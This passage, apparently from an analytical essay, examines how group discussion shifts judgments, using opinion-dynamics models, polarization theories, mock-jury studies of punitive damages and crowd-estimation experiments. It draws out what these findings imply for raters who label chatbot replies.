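Bauer and Haret show that large groups tend to recover from this reversal. Supporters of the better option are now the dissenters, and if enough of them remain, they share the evidence they had kept to themselves. A six-person panel may have no supporters of that option left. A chair could reduce the risk by asking the majority for its reasons too before anyone revises a score.

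### Influence without evidence

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model of opinion change in which nobody gives reasons. Each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's estimates, using fixed weights. As long as everybody influences everybody else, at least indirectly, and keeps some weight on their own view, they all converge on the same weighted average of the starting estimates. Each person's weight in that average depends on who listens to whom.

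The six raters from before scored the letter 2, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 7. If each gives equal weight to all six scores, they reach the mean of 4.83 in one step. Suppose instead that the rater who gave a 2 keeps 90% of the weight on her own view and divides the rest equally among the others. Each of the others puts 50% on their own view, 30% on hers, and 5% on each of the remaining four. Her opening score then carries 75% of the weight in the final answer and the others carry 5% each, so the group settles at 2.85. If the weights favor the rater who gave a 7 in the same way, the group settles at 6.35. The letter fails at 2.85 and passes at 6.35, although the opening scores are the same.

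Giving one rater 75% of the weight would be reasonable if she alone had read the message about dementia, but not if she were merely confident. The DeGroot model treats both cases the same way. In the model, a group's opinions can also never leave the range of its members' first opinions, so three people who each say 70% stay at 70% whatever evidence they hold.

Confident people with extreme views can pull a group's average toward their end of the scale. Turner and Smaldino, in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, propose this as an explanation of why groups become more extreme, and a simpler one than theories that rest on doubtful assumptions about psychology. But raters who still disagree after talking may have listened sensibly. Banerjee and Compte, in *Consensus and Disagreement*, analyse people who choose their own averaging rule to serve their interests.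 These people choose DeGroot's rule only if they hear one another's opinions without distortion. With even a little noise, they do better to keep giving substantial weight to their first opinion, so some disagreement survives.

### Why groups polarize

Group polarization occurs when discussion moves members' private views further in the direction they already leaned. Glaeser and Sunstein recount early psychology experiments in which Americans became more willing to take risks after talking, but Taiwanese participants became more cautious on many of the same questions. The group's median view before discussion best predicted the direction of the shift.

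Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization* describes one explanation, persuasive arguments theory, in which every issue has a pool of possible arguments and people draw on those that support their initial attitudes. A group that leans one way therefore produces more arguments for that side, and each member hears some new ones. The members do learn something, but from a biased sample of the arguments. If seven of the ten arguments the raters know are against the letter, a full discussion will leave them more opposed to it, even if people outside the room know ten good arguments for it.

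According to social comparison theory, people want to see themselves, and to be seen by others, as holding an admired position. A rater who thinks she is more protective of old people than most may discover that everyone in the room gave the letter a 3, and move to a 2 to stay more protective than the others. Conformity can also change people's answers. Glaeser and Sunstein cite an experiment on whether society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. When asked alone, 19% of people agreed, but 58% did when they faced the shared opinion of four others.

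Glaeser and Sunstein cite research finding that learning other people's conclusions, without their reasons, can be enough to produce polarization. This suggests that persuasive arguments are not the whole explanation. The shift may still be rational, because a conclusion is also evidence if the person who reached it knows something. Hearing that others agree may also make people more confident and so more willing to move away from the middle of the scale. Sunstein (2007), in *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, attributes polarization to both pooled information and peer pressure, which seems the safest reading.

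A group's announced decision can also shift when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 70% of a large pool of raters find the letter acceptable, and a developer divides them at random into groups of five that each announce their majority view. About 84% of the groups will call it acceptable, and with groups of 11 the figure is 92%. The increase over 70% comes entirely from the majority rule. A researcher who compared each group's verdict with the median of its members' first votes would correctly find no shift.

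Sobel describes another explanation, from the economists Kfir Eliaz, Debraj Ray and Ronny Razin, that requires neither new information nor social pressure. A group member's choice matters only when it decides the outcome. Someone who weighs probabilities unevenly, as people do in some well-known gambling experiments, may therefore choose differently in a group than alone. For example, someone torn between a safe and a risky option will choose the safe one if the group is likely enough to choose it anyway.

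### What counts as information for a value question

The calculation that turns 70% into 93% treats each person's opinion as evidence. Sobel's working paper contrasts this with combining preferences. If everyone in a group prefers one option to another, people usually accept that the group should too, and choosing differently would override everybody. But if members are reporting what their own limited evidence suggests, the combined evidence can rightly lead the group to an option none of them recommended.

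A rater who gives the letter a 6 could be reporting how much they approve of it, or how good it seems based on what they noticed. If six raters all give a 6 in the first sense, their agreement is no reason to announce an 8. If they mean the second, they may have noticed different things in the letter's favour, and an 8 could be right. Developers rarely ask raters which they mean, and many raters probably mean some of both.

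Discussion can give people several kinds of good reasons to change a value judgment. The simplest are facts about consequences, such as whether the mother could still pay for her care after giving up the house.

People can also point out considerations that others overlooked. One rater might ask whether the others would object if the user had hired a solicitor to write an equally persuasive letter. A rater may then realise that she objects to the user's aim and that her objection has little to do with the chatbot, even though she has learned no new facts about the chat. Raters can also report what is at stake for people like them. Someone who gave a house to his children and regretted it may know what that loss is like, while the rest of the group can only guess.

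Sometimes discussion only clarifies the terms. If two raters took "acceptable" to mean that the chatbot should be allowed to write the letter, and four took it to mean that the daughter was right to send it, they were answering different questions. Their scores may change a lot once they agree on one meaning, even though nobody has learned anything new about the mother. The change still improves the training signal, because an average of answers to different questions has no clear meaning.

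Reasons do not add up the way independent observations do. If three raters all say that an old person's dependence on her children makes consent doubtful, the group has heard one reason three times, and it would count only once in the models. Still, that three people found it convincing may be some evidence that it is a good reason, particularly if they came to it from different moral outlooks. Sobel makes a related point about experiments in which everyone receives identical materials. People's different reactions suggest that they interpret the materials differently, and he treats those interpretations as if they were different information.

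Knowing a speaker's initial outlook helps listeners interpret what they say. Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, study groups whose members have different initial beliefs that others can't observe. When those initial beliefs are independent of one another, some private information stays hidden, and in large groups communication breaks down entirely. A rater who hears only "unacceptable" faces a small version of this problem, since the speaker may have noticed something in the chat or may simply be strict. Discussion has an advantage over exchanging scores here because hearing the speaker's reasons helps the rater distinguish these possibilities.

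### If there is no truth to track

Someone who denies that moral questions have right answers will object that none of this applies. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that exactly one option is "objectively or intersubjectively correct". Without a correct option, nobody can be 70% likely to be right and no evidence can show which option is right. Discussion would replace one set of attitudes with another, and a developer would have no more reason to train on the later set than on the earlier one.

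The objection doesn't apply to factual mistakes. For the remaining cases, one reply is that discussion can expose inconsistent judgments. A rater may reject the letter to the mother but approve the same letter to a father in the same condition. Even if neither verdict is true, she probably doesn't want a chatbot to follow both, and another rater may notice the conflict if she misses it.

Discussion can also make a group's views more coherent. Bauer and Haret mention research suggesting that it leaves preferences less prone to voting paradoxes. In the earlier cycle, equal thirds of the raters ranked the refusal (A), the letter with advice about a solicitor (B) and the letter alone (C) in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Suppose discussion persuades everyone that the real question is how much help to give. The last third, who most want to help, would then rank the replies C, B, A,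 because B helps more than A. B would now beat each of the others by two to one, so there would be no cycle.

Consistency is a weak standard, however, because a group can be consistently cruel. A rater with two conflicting judgments also can't use consistency alone to decide which to give up. Whoever persuades the group that the question is about helpfulness, when it could have been about protecting the mother, greatly influences which reply wins.

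Another reply, based on reflective endorsement, is that a change counts as an improvement by a person's own standards if she still accepts it after thinking it over and learning how it came about. This test assumes no moral truth beyond what she would accept on reflection. It also explains what is wrong with following a confident first speaker, since most people would not want their view of the letter to be settled by who spoke first and how confidently.

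People who have been manipulated also endorse the result. Credulous members of a group become more confident as well as more mistaken. Endorsement is therefore better evidence of learning when the person knows what produced the change. A researcher could tell raters that all the speakers were relying on the same message, or that a coin toss had decided who spoke first, and then ask whether they stand by their new scores. A rater who goes back to her old score shows that she does not regard the change as learning, and the researcher needs no moral theory to see this.

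### Telling information from drift

Researchers can include questions that have an answer key and check whether discussion makes the answers more accurate. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017) reports such a gain on general knowledge questions, after averaging the answers that several small groups had agreed on. Factual questions about the chats themselves would be more relevant to a developer. If discussion makes raters better at saying whether the mother has dementia, it is passing on at least some information. But the same group might learn that fact correctly and then follow its most indignant member on the verdict. An answer key also cannot measure whether people have understood what someone else has at stake in the case.

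When separate groups judge the same case, their agreement may reflect only a shared bias, and their disagreement may not mean they judged badly. In Glaeser and Sunstein's example, many trios estimate the same quantity. If each trio averages its members' private estimates, the results have a variance of about 0.013 between trios. If the members instead share their readings and use them correctly, the variance is 0.061. Yet across many quantities the shared estimates are more accurate, with an error variance of 0.14 against 0.17. The averages agree more closely because each person cautiously stays near 0 when estimating alone. A researcher therefore can't conclude that discussion did harm just because its results vary more between groups than averages of private estimates do, and should also check whether the variation shrinks as the groups get larger.

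Asking people for a private judgment after the meeting, preferably some days later, helps show whether they changed their minds or only their public answers. If the group announced a 3 and its members privately return to 2, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 7, the announcement reflected a decision rule or politeness. If their private scores stay near 3, they have probably changed their minds, though not necessarily for a good reason. Glaeser and Sunstein note that polarization occurs even when people answer anonymously. Credulous raters who counted the same evidence three times would still give their changed scores in private. A delayed judgment can also miss real learning, since people forget arguments.

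Researchers can also check a shift in ratings by changing the response scale. If discussion makes raters harsher on a scale from 0 to 8, it should usually also make them harsher when they compare the letter with other letters or answer yes or no. A shift that appears on only one scale may come from how people use its numbers. But a real shift from 7 to 5 won't change a yes-or-no answer if 4 or more counts as acceptable, and a rater who already gave a 0 cannot record a stronger objection. A shift that appears on every scale could still come from social pressure, because a forceful first speaker can pull the group toward her view on all of them.

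## Mock juries and the severity shift

American civil juries sometimes order a company to pay punitive damages, a sum added to compensation to punish the company and deter others. The jurors have to agree on how badly the company behaved and then on a dollar amount, and the law gives them no correct figure. Raters who must agree on one score for a chatbot's reply face a similar task.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher David Schkade studied this task twice, first pooling private judgments by computer, then having more than 3,000 people deliberate. The effect of discussion depended on whether people were deciding yes or no, giving a rating or naming an amount of money.

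### Agreement about blame, disagreement about money

For the first study, published in 1998, the researchers paid 899 voters in Travis County, Texas, $35 each to judge short accounts of customers suing companies over injuries. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (*Assessing Punitive Damages*, 1997) wrote ten cases and varied the size of the company and, in some cases, the harm to the customer. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how outrageous the company's behaviour was or how severely it deserved punishment, or they named an award in dollars.

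Participants did not discuss the cases. A computer drew random groups of twelve and took each group's median as the verdict of a statistical jury. One statistical jury's verdicts predicted another's well on both rating scales. Groups made up entirely of rich, poor, white, black, old or young participants also put the cases in much the same order. But one group's median dollar amount predicted another's poorly.

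The researchers borrow their explanation from experiments in which people assign numbers to the brightness of lights or the loudness of tones. If participants aren't told what number to give a particular tone, their numbers vary widely. A fixed reference point, called a modulus, brings the numbers much closer together. Dollars start at zero but have no upper limit and no reference point. Suppose two jurors both think that one company behaved twice as badly as another. The first juror awards $100,000 and $200,000, and the second awards $3 million and $6 million. They agree about relative blame, but a jury's award will depend heavily on which of them sits on it.

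Not all of the variation in dollar awards is arbitrary. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, found that the size of the company strongly affected awards, and jurors may reasonably think that a large company needs a larger penalty. But company size cannot explain why different groups gave different amounts in the same case.

Participants agreed about blame, but more closely on the order of the cases than on the exact ratings. All the cases concerned injuries to customers, and the researchers left open whether people would agree as well about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. Those subjects are probably more like the topics on which a chatbot's raters disagree.

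### From private judgments to a joint verdict

For the second study, reported in *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade recruited 3,048 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona. The participants formed 509 juries, nearly all with six members, and heard injury cases from a set of 15 based on real lawsuits.

The mock jurors watched a video of an actor reading a summary of the case and followed along on paper. *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004), a critique by a Duke University law professor, describes one summary. A child opened a supposedly childproof cap, swallowed the medicine inside and suffered permanent damage to her respiratory system. A trial jury had already ordered the manufacturer to pay $200,000 in compensation, and the mock jurors had to decide its punishment.

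Each juror first wrote down a private judgment, either in dollars or on a scale from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (extremely severe punishment). The jury then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous answer on the same scale. The jurors then repeated both steps with the other scale. About half of the participants began with dollars and half with the rating. Vidmar reports that 91% of juries agreed on a rating and 82% on a dollar award. The main analysis covers 401 juries.

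Sunstein and colleagues call their method a "deliberation shift analysis". It compares a jury's verdict with the median of the judgments its members gave before they talked. A jury of six severe people therefore counts as having become more severe only if its verdict is harsher than their median. This is a fairer test than comparing all juries with all individual jurors, because juries differ in who sits on them.

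#### Whether to punish

Juries usually followed the majority of their members' initial private views on whether to punish the company at all. A vote before the half-hour discussion would therefore have given the same answer in most cases. Discussion had more effect on how much punishment juries imposed.

#### How severely to punish

Discussion moved verdicts away from the middle of the 0-to-8 scale. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) reports that juries whose median rating before discussion was 4 or more tended to reach a higher rating, while those with a lower median tended to reach a lower one. Jurors were angry about a defective yacht on which a man nearly drowned, and their juries became angrier. They were less troubled by the case of a shopper who fell when an escalator stopped suddenly, and their juries were more lenient than the jurors had been individually.

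The shift resembles the group polarization found in many other experiments. It also makes the difference between mild and severe cases look larger than in the private judgments. Whether the larger difference is more accurate depends on why people changed their judgments, and we can't tell that from these ratings.

#### How many dollars to award

Dollar awards mostly went up after deliberation. Of the 330 verdicts above zero, 83% exceeded the median award the jury's own members had favored beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues call this a severity shift. Averaged across cases, the median verdict was $1.51 million for real juries and $409,200 for statistical juries. In the yacht case, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. Juries awarded at least as much as any member had wanted beforehand 27% of the time.

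Counting only verdicts above zero could exaggerate the shift, because it leaves out juries that were led by deliberation to award nothing. But even if none of the 71 juries left out went above its median, about 68% of all 401 juries would still have done so.

Sunstein gives three extreme examples from the raw data. The table adds the median and mean of each jury's private judgments. He lists only five judgments for two of the juries.

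| Private judgments, in millions of dollars | Median | Mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 2, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 2, 5, 10 | 2 | 3.5 | 50 |
| 2, 2, 2.5, 50, 100 | 2.5 | 31.3 | 100 |

The third jury shows why the choice of baseline matters. Its verdict was 40 times its median but only about three times its mean. Dollar judgments often include a few very large figures, which raise the mean well above the median. A jury that averaged its members' figures would therefore appear to have become more severe when compared with its median, even if nobody had made an argument.

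However, averaging is unlikely to explain most of the shift. An average cannot exceed the highest private judgment, but the awards in the first two juries did. Averaging should also produce larger shifts when members start far apart, because the gap between the mean and the median then tends to be wider. But Sunstein reports that juries whose members largely agreed at the start showed the same shift as juries whose members disagreed.

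### Agreement within juries and variation between them

Sunstein and colleagues found that real juries were also less predictable than statistical ones, so discussion didn't make up for the higher awards by treating similar companies more alike. For a case with a median award of $2 million, they estimated that the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles was $0.69 million to $8.22 million for statistical juries and $0.30 million to $15.48 million for real juries. The 90th percentile was therefore about 12 times the 10th without discussion and about 52 times the 10th with it.

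The missing reference point is a plausible explanation. Jurors can agree among themselves on what counts as a serious amount of money, but they do not learn what other juries have settled on. One jury may take the first large number somebody mentions as its reference point, while another may take a small number. Each jury can then reach unanimity even as the juries move further apart.

Groups that pool different private evidence can rightly vary more, as in Glaeser and Sunstein's example. But all the jurors on a given case received the same summary, so any private evidence had to come from their own experience or from how they interpreted it. A company facing one of these juries would have struggled to predict what its conduct would cost.

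### Why the awards rose

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the severity shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. In the medicine case, a juror who wants to raise the award can say that a large manufacturer will hardly notice $200,000. A juror who wants to lower it must ask the others to sympathize with a company that played down a known danger to children. If jurors accept the first kind of argument more often, awards will rise even if they began with moderate views.

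The researchers tested this idea by asking 87 law students which position would be easier to argue for. 55% chose higher awards and 15% chose lower awards. This is thin evidence, because the students' opinions about which argument would be easier don't show that it persuades anyone. Law students have also had more practice than most jurors in arguing either side of a dispute. A stronger test would give jurors equally long arguments for both sides and measure how far each argument moved them.

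Even if the asymmetry exists, it may reflect either information or drift, and both would produce the same severity shift. The argument for a higher award might persuade people because a small penalty would not change a large company's behaviour, or because they don't want to look soft on a company that hurt a child.

*Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, an earlier draft by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, analysed the same experiment differently. It reported that discussion raised large awards and lowered small ones, which they interpreted as ordinary group polarization. The published article reports a general upward shift. The share of verdicts at or above the highest juror's judgment also changed, from 21% in the draft to 27% in the article. Treating awards of zero differently could produce such a change, because low awards fall if the analysis includes juries that moved to zero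 and may rise if it excludes them. Both versions report that discussion raised large awards and made awards less predictable. The claim that it also raised small awards is less secure, and is the hardest part of the evidence to explain as ordinary polarization.

### The leniency shift in criminal juries

Mock juries in criminal cases tend to move in the opposite direction. In 1988 the psychologists Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reported that a faction favouring acquittal has more influence than an equally large faction favouring conviction. A jury that starts evenly divided is therefore more likely to acquit than to convict, a pattern known as the leniency shift.

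MacCoun and Kerr traced the advantage that jurors who favor acquittal have in persuading others to the rule that jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. Someone who wants to acquit needs to establish only one such doubt, while someone who wants to convict has to answer all of them. When they instead told jurors to decide which side's case was more probable, the advantage disappeared.

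The facts jurors hear also affect which way discussion moves them. Vidmar describes an experiment by Martin Kaplan and Charles Miller in which some mock juries heard facts that incriminated a defendant and others heard facts that supported his innocence. Discussion moved the first group toward guilt and the second away from it. In some juries, the members all heard the facts in the same order, and in others they heard them in different orders. Members who heard the facts in different orders remembered and shared more of them, which suggests they had more to tell one another.

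Labelling guidelines can give one side a similar advantage. Suppose a developer tells the six raters to mark the letter about the family house unacceptable only if it is clearly harmful. A rater who defends the letter then only has to raise a doubt, perhaps that the mother may want to move. If the guidelines instead say to mark the letter acceptable only if it is clearly safe, the same doubt helps the raters who object to it. Discussion could amplify the effect of either instruction, even when the private scores differ little.

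### Were the cases too one-sided?

Vidmar argues that the severity shift may come from the case materials. Only two of the 13 sentences in the medicine summary presented the manufacturer's position, so jurors could easily find arguments against the manufacturer but had little to defend it with. He suggests that a balanced summary might have produced no shift or even lower awards.

This is a serious objection to any claim that juries naturally become more severe. It fits the high ratings well, because people who receive mostly damaging facts will have mostly damaging things to say. It does less to explain why dollar awards and ratings shifted differently in mild cases, since the jurors used the same materials for both. Vidmar examined only the one summary printed in an appendix to the article, so the other summaries may have been more balanced or less so.

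He also objects that participants made several judgments in a row. They had all discussed the company's punishment on the first scale before giving private judgments on the second, so the first discussion may have influenced those judgments. If it had already made participants more severe, the second comparison would understate the total shift. The order could also have changed how they understood the second question. Varying the order helps balance such effects but does not remove them.

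A more realistic experiment gives Vidmar some support. Stephan Landsman, Shari Diamond and colleagues filmed actors performing a two-and-a-half-hour trial, based on a real one about a dangerous product, with lawyers for both sides and instructions from a judge. Eligible jurors watched the film and deliberated. Vidmar reports that awards varied much less between juries than between individual jurors before discussion.

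That comparison favours groups even without discussion, because the average of six independent judgments has only about 41% of the standard deviation of one judgment. A fair test compares juries with statistical juries of the same size, as the Phoenix study did. Vidmar also quotes an email from Michael Saks, one of the researchers, who says the experiment showed no apparent upward shift. Saks adds that in trials that settled all the questions together, juries could be expected to award less than individuals who had not deliberated. His figure combines the chance of any award with its size, so it could fall if juries found against the company less often, even if the awards they did make were larger.

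Outside the laboratory, punitive awards are usually modest. Vidmar and Mary Rose collected 270 awards in Florida and found a median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 0.7 to 1. Judges often reduce very large awards after the trial. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, a review of research on actual civil juries, concludes that jurors usually weigh conflicting evidence with reasonable strategies, though these sometimes mislead them. But court records do not include the figures jurors privately favored before deliberation, so a severity shift could still have occurred if those figures were even lower than the awards.

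Another study, by Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues, compared judges with juries in 45 large counties. Vidmar reports that judges and juries awarded punitive damages about equally often and in similar proportion to compensation, although juries' awards covered a wider range. This comparison is also indirect because judges differ from jurors in experience as well as in deciding alone.

Exxon funded the mock-jury research while appealing a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and it cited the research in its litigation. The researchers say that Exxon bears no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. Vidmar raises the funding but argues against the experiments on their merits. He also took a side in the legal dispute by helping to draft a brief to the Supreme Court that disputed the researchers' policy claims. The funding is a good reason to look closely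 at the choice of cases and the way results were summarised, though the one-sided medicine case would deserve that scrutiny whoever had funded the research.

### Could the higher verdicts have been right?

Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that without an independent theory of what juries should award, they cannot rule out that discussion improved the verdicts. They add, however, that their data do not support this view.

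One possible standard for grading juries comes from economics. Sunstein explains that punitive damages can make up for wrongdoing that escapes detection, so a company that pays compensation for only half the harm it causes should pay double in the cases it loses. But when he and his colleagues told people how likely a company was to escape detection, the information did not affect their awards. Most people also rejected changing penalties for this reason. A researcher could grade juries by this standard, but most participants would not accept it as a measure of what they were trying to do.

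The jurors may also have had good reasons to go beyond their private judgments, because they may have combined what each of them knew, like the rational groups in Sobel's model. One juror might have known from working in packaging that safer caps cost very little, and another might have known how a regulator's warning usually reaches a company. Together, these facts could justify a higher award than any juror had considered alone.

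This defence best explains the ratings, where severe cases moved up and mild ones moved down. It explains the dollar awards less well if small awards really did rise, because new facts that make a company seem less blameworthy should normally reduce both its rating and its penalty. Jurors might instead have learned something about money, such as how much a large company earns and how big a penalty it would notice. But awards in the same case spread out, so this explanation requires that some juries had a member who knew this and others did not.

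Thirty minutes may also have been too short. A jury might quickly find a number everyone will accept but need longer to examine why its members started with different ones. Real jurors have usually spent days or weeks hearing evidence before they deliberate, so the study is better evidence about short discussions of thin summaries than about deliberation after a trial. Raters discussing a chatbot's replies would probably be closer to the study's conditions than to a courtroom's, because they would have one transcript to read and limited time.

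### Choosing a response scale for labels

The same six raters could answer several kinds of question about the letter, and the jury studies suggest that discussion would affect their answers to each kind differently.

| Type of answer | Question about the letter | Effect of discussion in the Phoenix study |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the letter acceptable? | Juries usually followed the initial majority |
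| Bounded rating | How acceptable is it, from 0 to 8? | Ratings moved away from the middle |
| Open-ended amount | How many penalty points should the chatbot lose, with no maximum? | Awards usually rose and became less predictable |

Discussion may be least useful for yes-or-no labels if the developer wants only the group's verdict. But getting the same verdict before and after discussion doesn't mean the raters found nothing new, since their confidence or reasons may have changed.

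The raters' private median for the letter was 5.5. If the jury pattern carried over, discussion would tend to push their verdict on it higher and their verdict on a letter with a median of 3 lower. A model trained on the scores given after discussion would then learn a larger difference between the two letters.

Open-ended amounts carry the greatest risk. They can enter a training signal through a rubric if raters can deduct any number of points for each fault. One group might deduct 10 points for failing to mention a solicitor and another 500. The two groups may consider the fault equally serious but use different scales. Unless the developer puts the numbers on a common scale before combining them, the second group will have far more influence.

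Sunstein and colleagues suggest avoiding this in court by having jurors rate a case on a bounded scale or rank it among example cases. A formula based on the wider population's judgments would then convert the result into dollars. Developers could similarly ask raters to place a fault between two examples with known penalties. This separates the judgment about seriousness from the choice of units. Somebody must still decide how the conversion works, and that decision can affect the chatbot's behaviour as much as the ratings do.

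Examples would also help with bounded scales. In the study of individuals, people tended to rate a case closer to the middle of the scale when they saw it alone than when they could compare it with others. A rater who sees only one letter might give it a 4 because they have no example of a 1 or a 7. Discussion cannot reliably fix this if everyone has seen only that letter.

Reference points can make answers more consistent, but they can also bias them. Vidmar cites an experiment by Saks and colleagues in which jurors received both a low and a high example of a compensation award. Their awards varied less than those of jurors who received no examples, but the average size did not change. In other experiments, awards rose when the plaintiff requested a large figure, and a lower figure from the defence could offset the increase. A developer can check for this bias by giving separate groups different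 reference letters and comparing the scores they assign to the same new letter.

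## Laboratory experiments on estimates and moral questions

Nobody could check the mock jurors' awards against a correct figure, but when a group estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower, a researcher can check whether discussion made its estimates more accurate. Psychologists have run nearly the same experiment with moral dilemmas, collecting private answers before and after people talk.

### A few small groups against a large crowd

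In September 2015, the audience at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires answered eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) report results from 5,180 people in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. Each person first had 20 seconds per question to write down an estimate. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight, while a sixth person wrote the answers down without taking part. At the end, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

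The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete records, or 1,400 people. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging all 1,400 first estimates. Averaging the agreed answers of three groups also gave less error than averaging their 15 members' first estimates. But the agreed answers of one or two groups were not reliably better than the average of their members' first estimates.

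Two other findings help explain this pattern. The typical group's answer was closer to the truth than the average of its members' answers before discussion, so discussion had reduced an error that people shared. Discussion also made the groups' answers differ more from one another, even though it brought the answers within each group closer together.

To see how these effects combine, suppose the correct answer is 100 and people's private estimates are independent, with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 20. After discussion, groups of five give answers that average 90, with the same standard deviation. The expected squared error of an average is the square of the shared error plus the variance of one answer divided by the number of answers.

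| Number of groups | Error when averaging members' private estimates | Error when averaging the groups' agreed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20² + 20²/5 = 480 | 10² + 20² = 500 |
| 4 | 20² + 20²/20 = 420 | 10² + 20²/4 = 200 |
| Very many | about 400 | about 100 |

Discussion reduces the error people share, but groups' answers vary so widely that a single group does slightly worse than the average of its members' private estimates. Averaging the answers of four groups removes much of that variation and leaves the smaller shared error. Averaging private estimates cannot bring the error below 400, however many there are, because people tend to err in the same direction. If labelling worked like this, a developer would do better to convene several small panels, kept separate from each other, than to rely on one, whose answer would depend partly on how its conversation happened to go.

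The developer would not need the panels to agree. Navajas and colleagues averaged five private answers given after discussion, each from a different group, and the result was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first estimates. It also had 26% less error than averaging answers from people in the same group.

People might have improved just because they answered twice, and the four questions they didn't discuss serve as a control for this. On those, averaging second answers instead of first ones reduced the error by less than 3%, whatever the crowd size. On the discussed questions, the average person's own error fell by 31%.

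It is less clear how the groups reached agreement in their minute of discussion. Navajas and colleagues compared the agreed answers with the results of seven formulas that groups might have applied to their members' first estimates, including the mean, the median and the most confident member's answer. The agreed answers were more accurate than all seven. In a follow-up, 100 students rated from 0 to 10 how much various procedures had helped them agree. Sharing arguments and reasoning together averaged 7.7, while averaging their estimates scored between 3.5 and 5.0 depending on the question. Following whoever sounded most confident scored 6.0 to 6.9, so by their own account the students also deferred to one another a good deal.

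In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford finds the result compelling but points out that a minute is not long for five people to discuss anything. He would like another research team to replicate the result.

### Exchanging numbers and exchanging reasons

The largest recent replication comes from the same laboratory, so it does not quite meet Stafford's request, but it does record what people said to one another. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people in online chatrooms, in groups of four. Even a single group's agreed answer tended to be more accurate than the average of its members' first estimates, with average errors of 0.72 and 1.18 respectively on a standardised scale. The laboratory has since run the protocol with language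 models in place of people (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*).

The researchers used the transcripts to distinguish two ways of reaching agreement. Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They can exchange numbers, drop the highest and lowest, and average the other two to get 350. Or they can exchange reasons, with one person saying that the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building and another estimating 3.5 metres per storey. This also gives 350, which is 26 metres too high. The researchers call the second approach collective Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, known for breaking hard quantities into parts that are easier to guess.

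These approaches can produce the same answer in real conversations too. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues reproduce two chats about the number of steps inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires. In one, people who had guessed 75, 100, 300 and 400 considered 300, then settled on 250. In the other, the group estimated the monument's height at about 70 metres, compared it to a 20-storey building, and multiplied by 15 steps per storey to get 300. Someone thought that was too many, and the group took off 50 steps without giving a reason, also settling on 250. The true figure is 206.

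Ten raters scored every conversation on how much the group combined its members' numbers and how much it built a new estimate from parts. Building a new estimate was weakly correlated with less error (−0.20), and combining numbers was weakly correlated with more (0.16). Groups that relied more on building new estimates had not started out more accurate. Groups that talked longer were not significantly more accurate. The most confident members did not write more messages than the others, which counts against the idea that they took over, although one confident message can have more influence than several hesitant ones.

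To test cause and effect, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues randomly assigned 60 new groups to watch a video telling them either to break the question into parts or to share their first estimates and combine them. The groups that broke questions down made smaller errors. Their agreed answers were more accurate than 73% of their members' first estimates, compared with 63% in the other groups. The difference in error was statistically significant on the test the researchers used, but it was small, and the confidence interval for its size included zero. I would put more weight on the direction of the difference, which agrees with the first study, than on its size.

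A third experiment tested whether people benefited from working together or only from the method. All 160 participants learned to break questions down, half of them alone, writing out their calculations, and half in groups. Working alone helped, but working in a group helped more. Phrases such as "too much" and "too little" were more common in the group chats, and people who used more of this language made smaller errors afterwards. One possible explanation is that other people are more likely than you are to notice an implausible number in your calculation.

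Raters could break up the question about the letter in the same way. They could ask whether the mother understands what she would be signing, whether she could afford care afterwards, and how much pressure the letter puts on her. Someone could check the answers to the first two. Combining the answers is harder. The number of steps in a staircase is the number of storeys times the steps per storey, but raters have no comparable rule for deciding how much pressure is too much.

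### When people see only the numbers

In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing published an experiment in which 144 people answered factual questions and then reconsidered their answers over several rounds. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' answers, some saw the full list, and a control group saw neither. Nobody could give reasons for their answers. Seeing the others' answers narrowed the spread without a matching gain in the accuracy of the group's average, yet people became more confident.

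Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) explain in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* that people who see others' estimates usually move toward the most common values. If most of the crowd is wrong in the same direction, the answers bunch more tightly around the wrong value, and the crowd appears to agree.

Seeing other people's numbers can help or harm a group's estimate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on how far influence is concentrated in a few people. For instance, listening mostly to one member helps or hurts depending on whether her first estimate was closer to the truth than the group's average.

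People also respond to how sure others seem. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, showed 59 participants another person's answer to a factual question and how confident that person was, then recorded how the participants revised their own answers. In simulations using a model built from these revisions, some groups converged and others stayed split.

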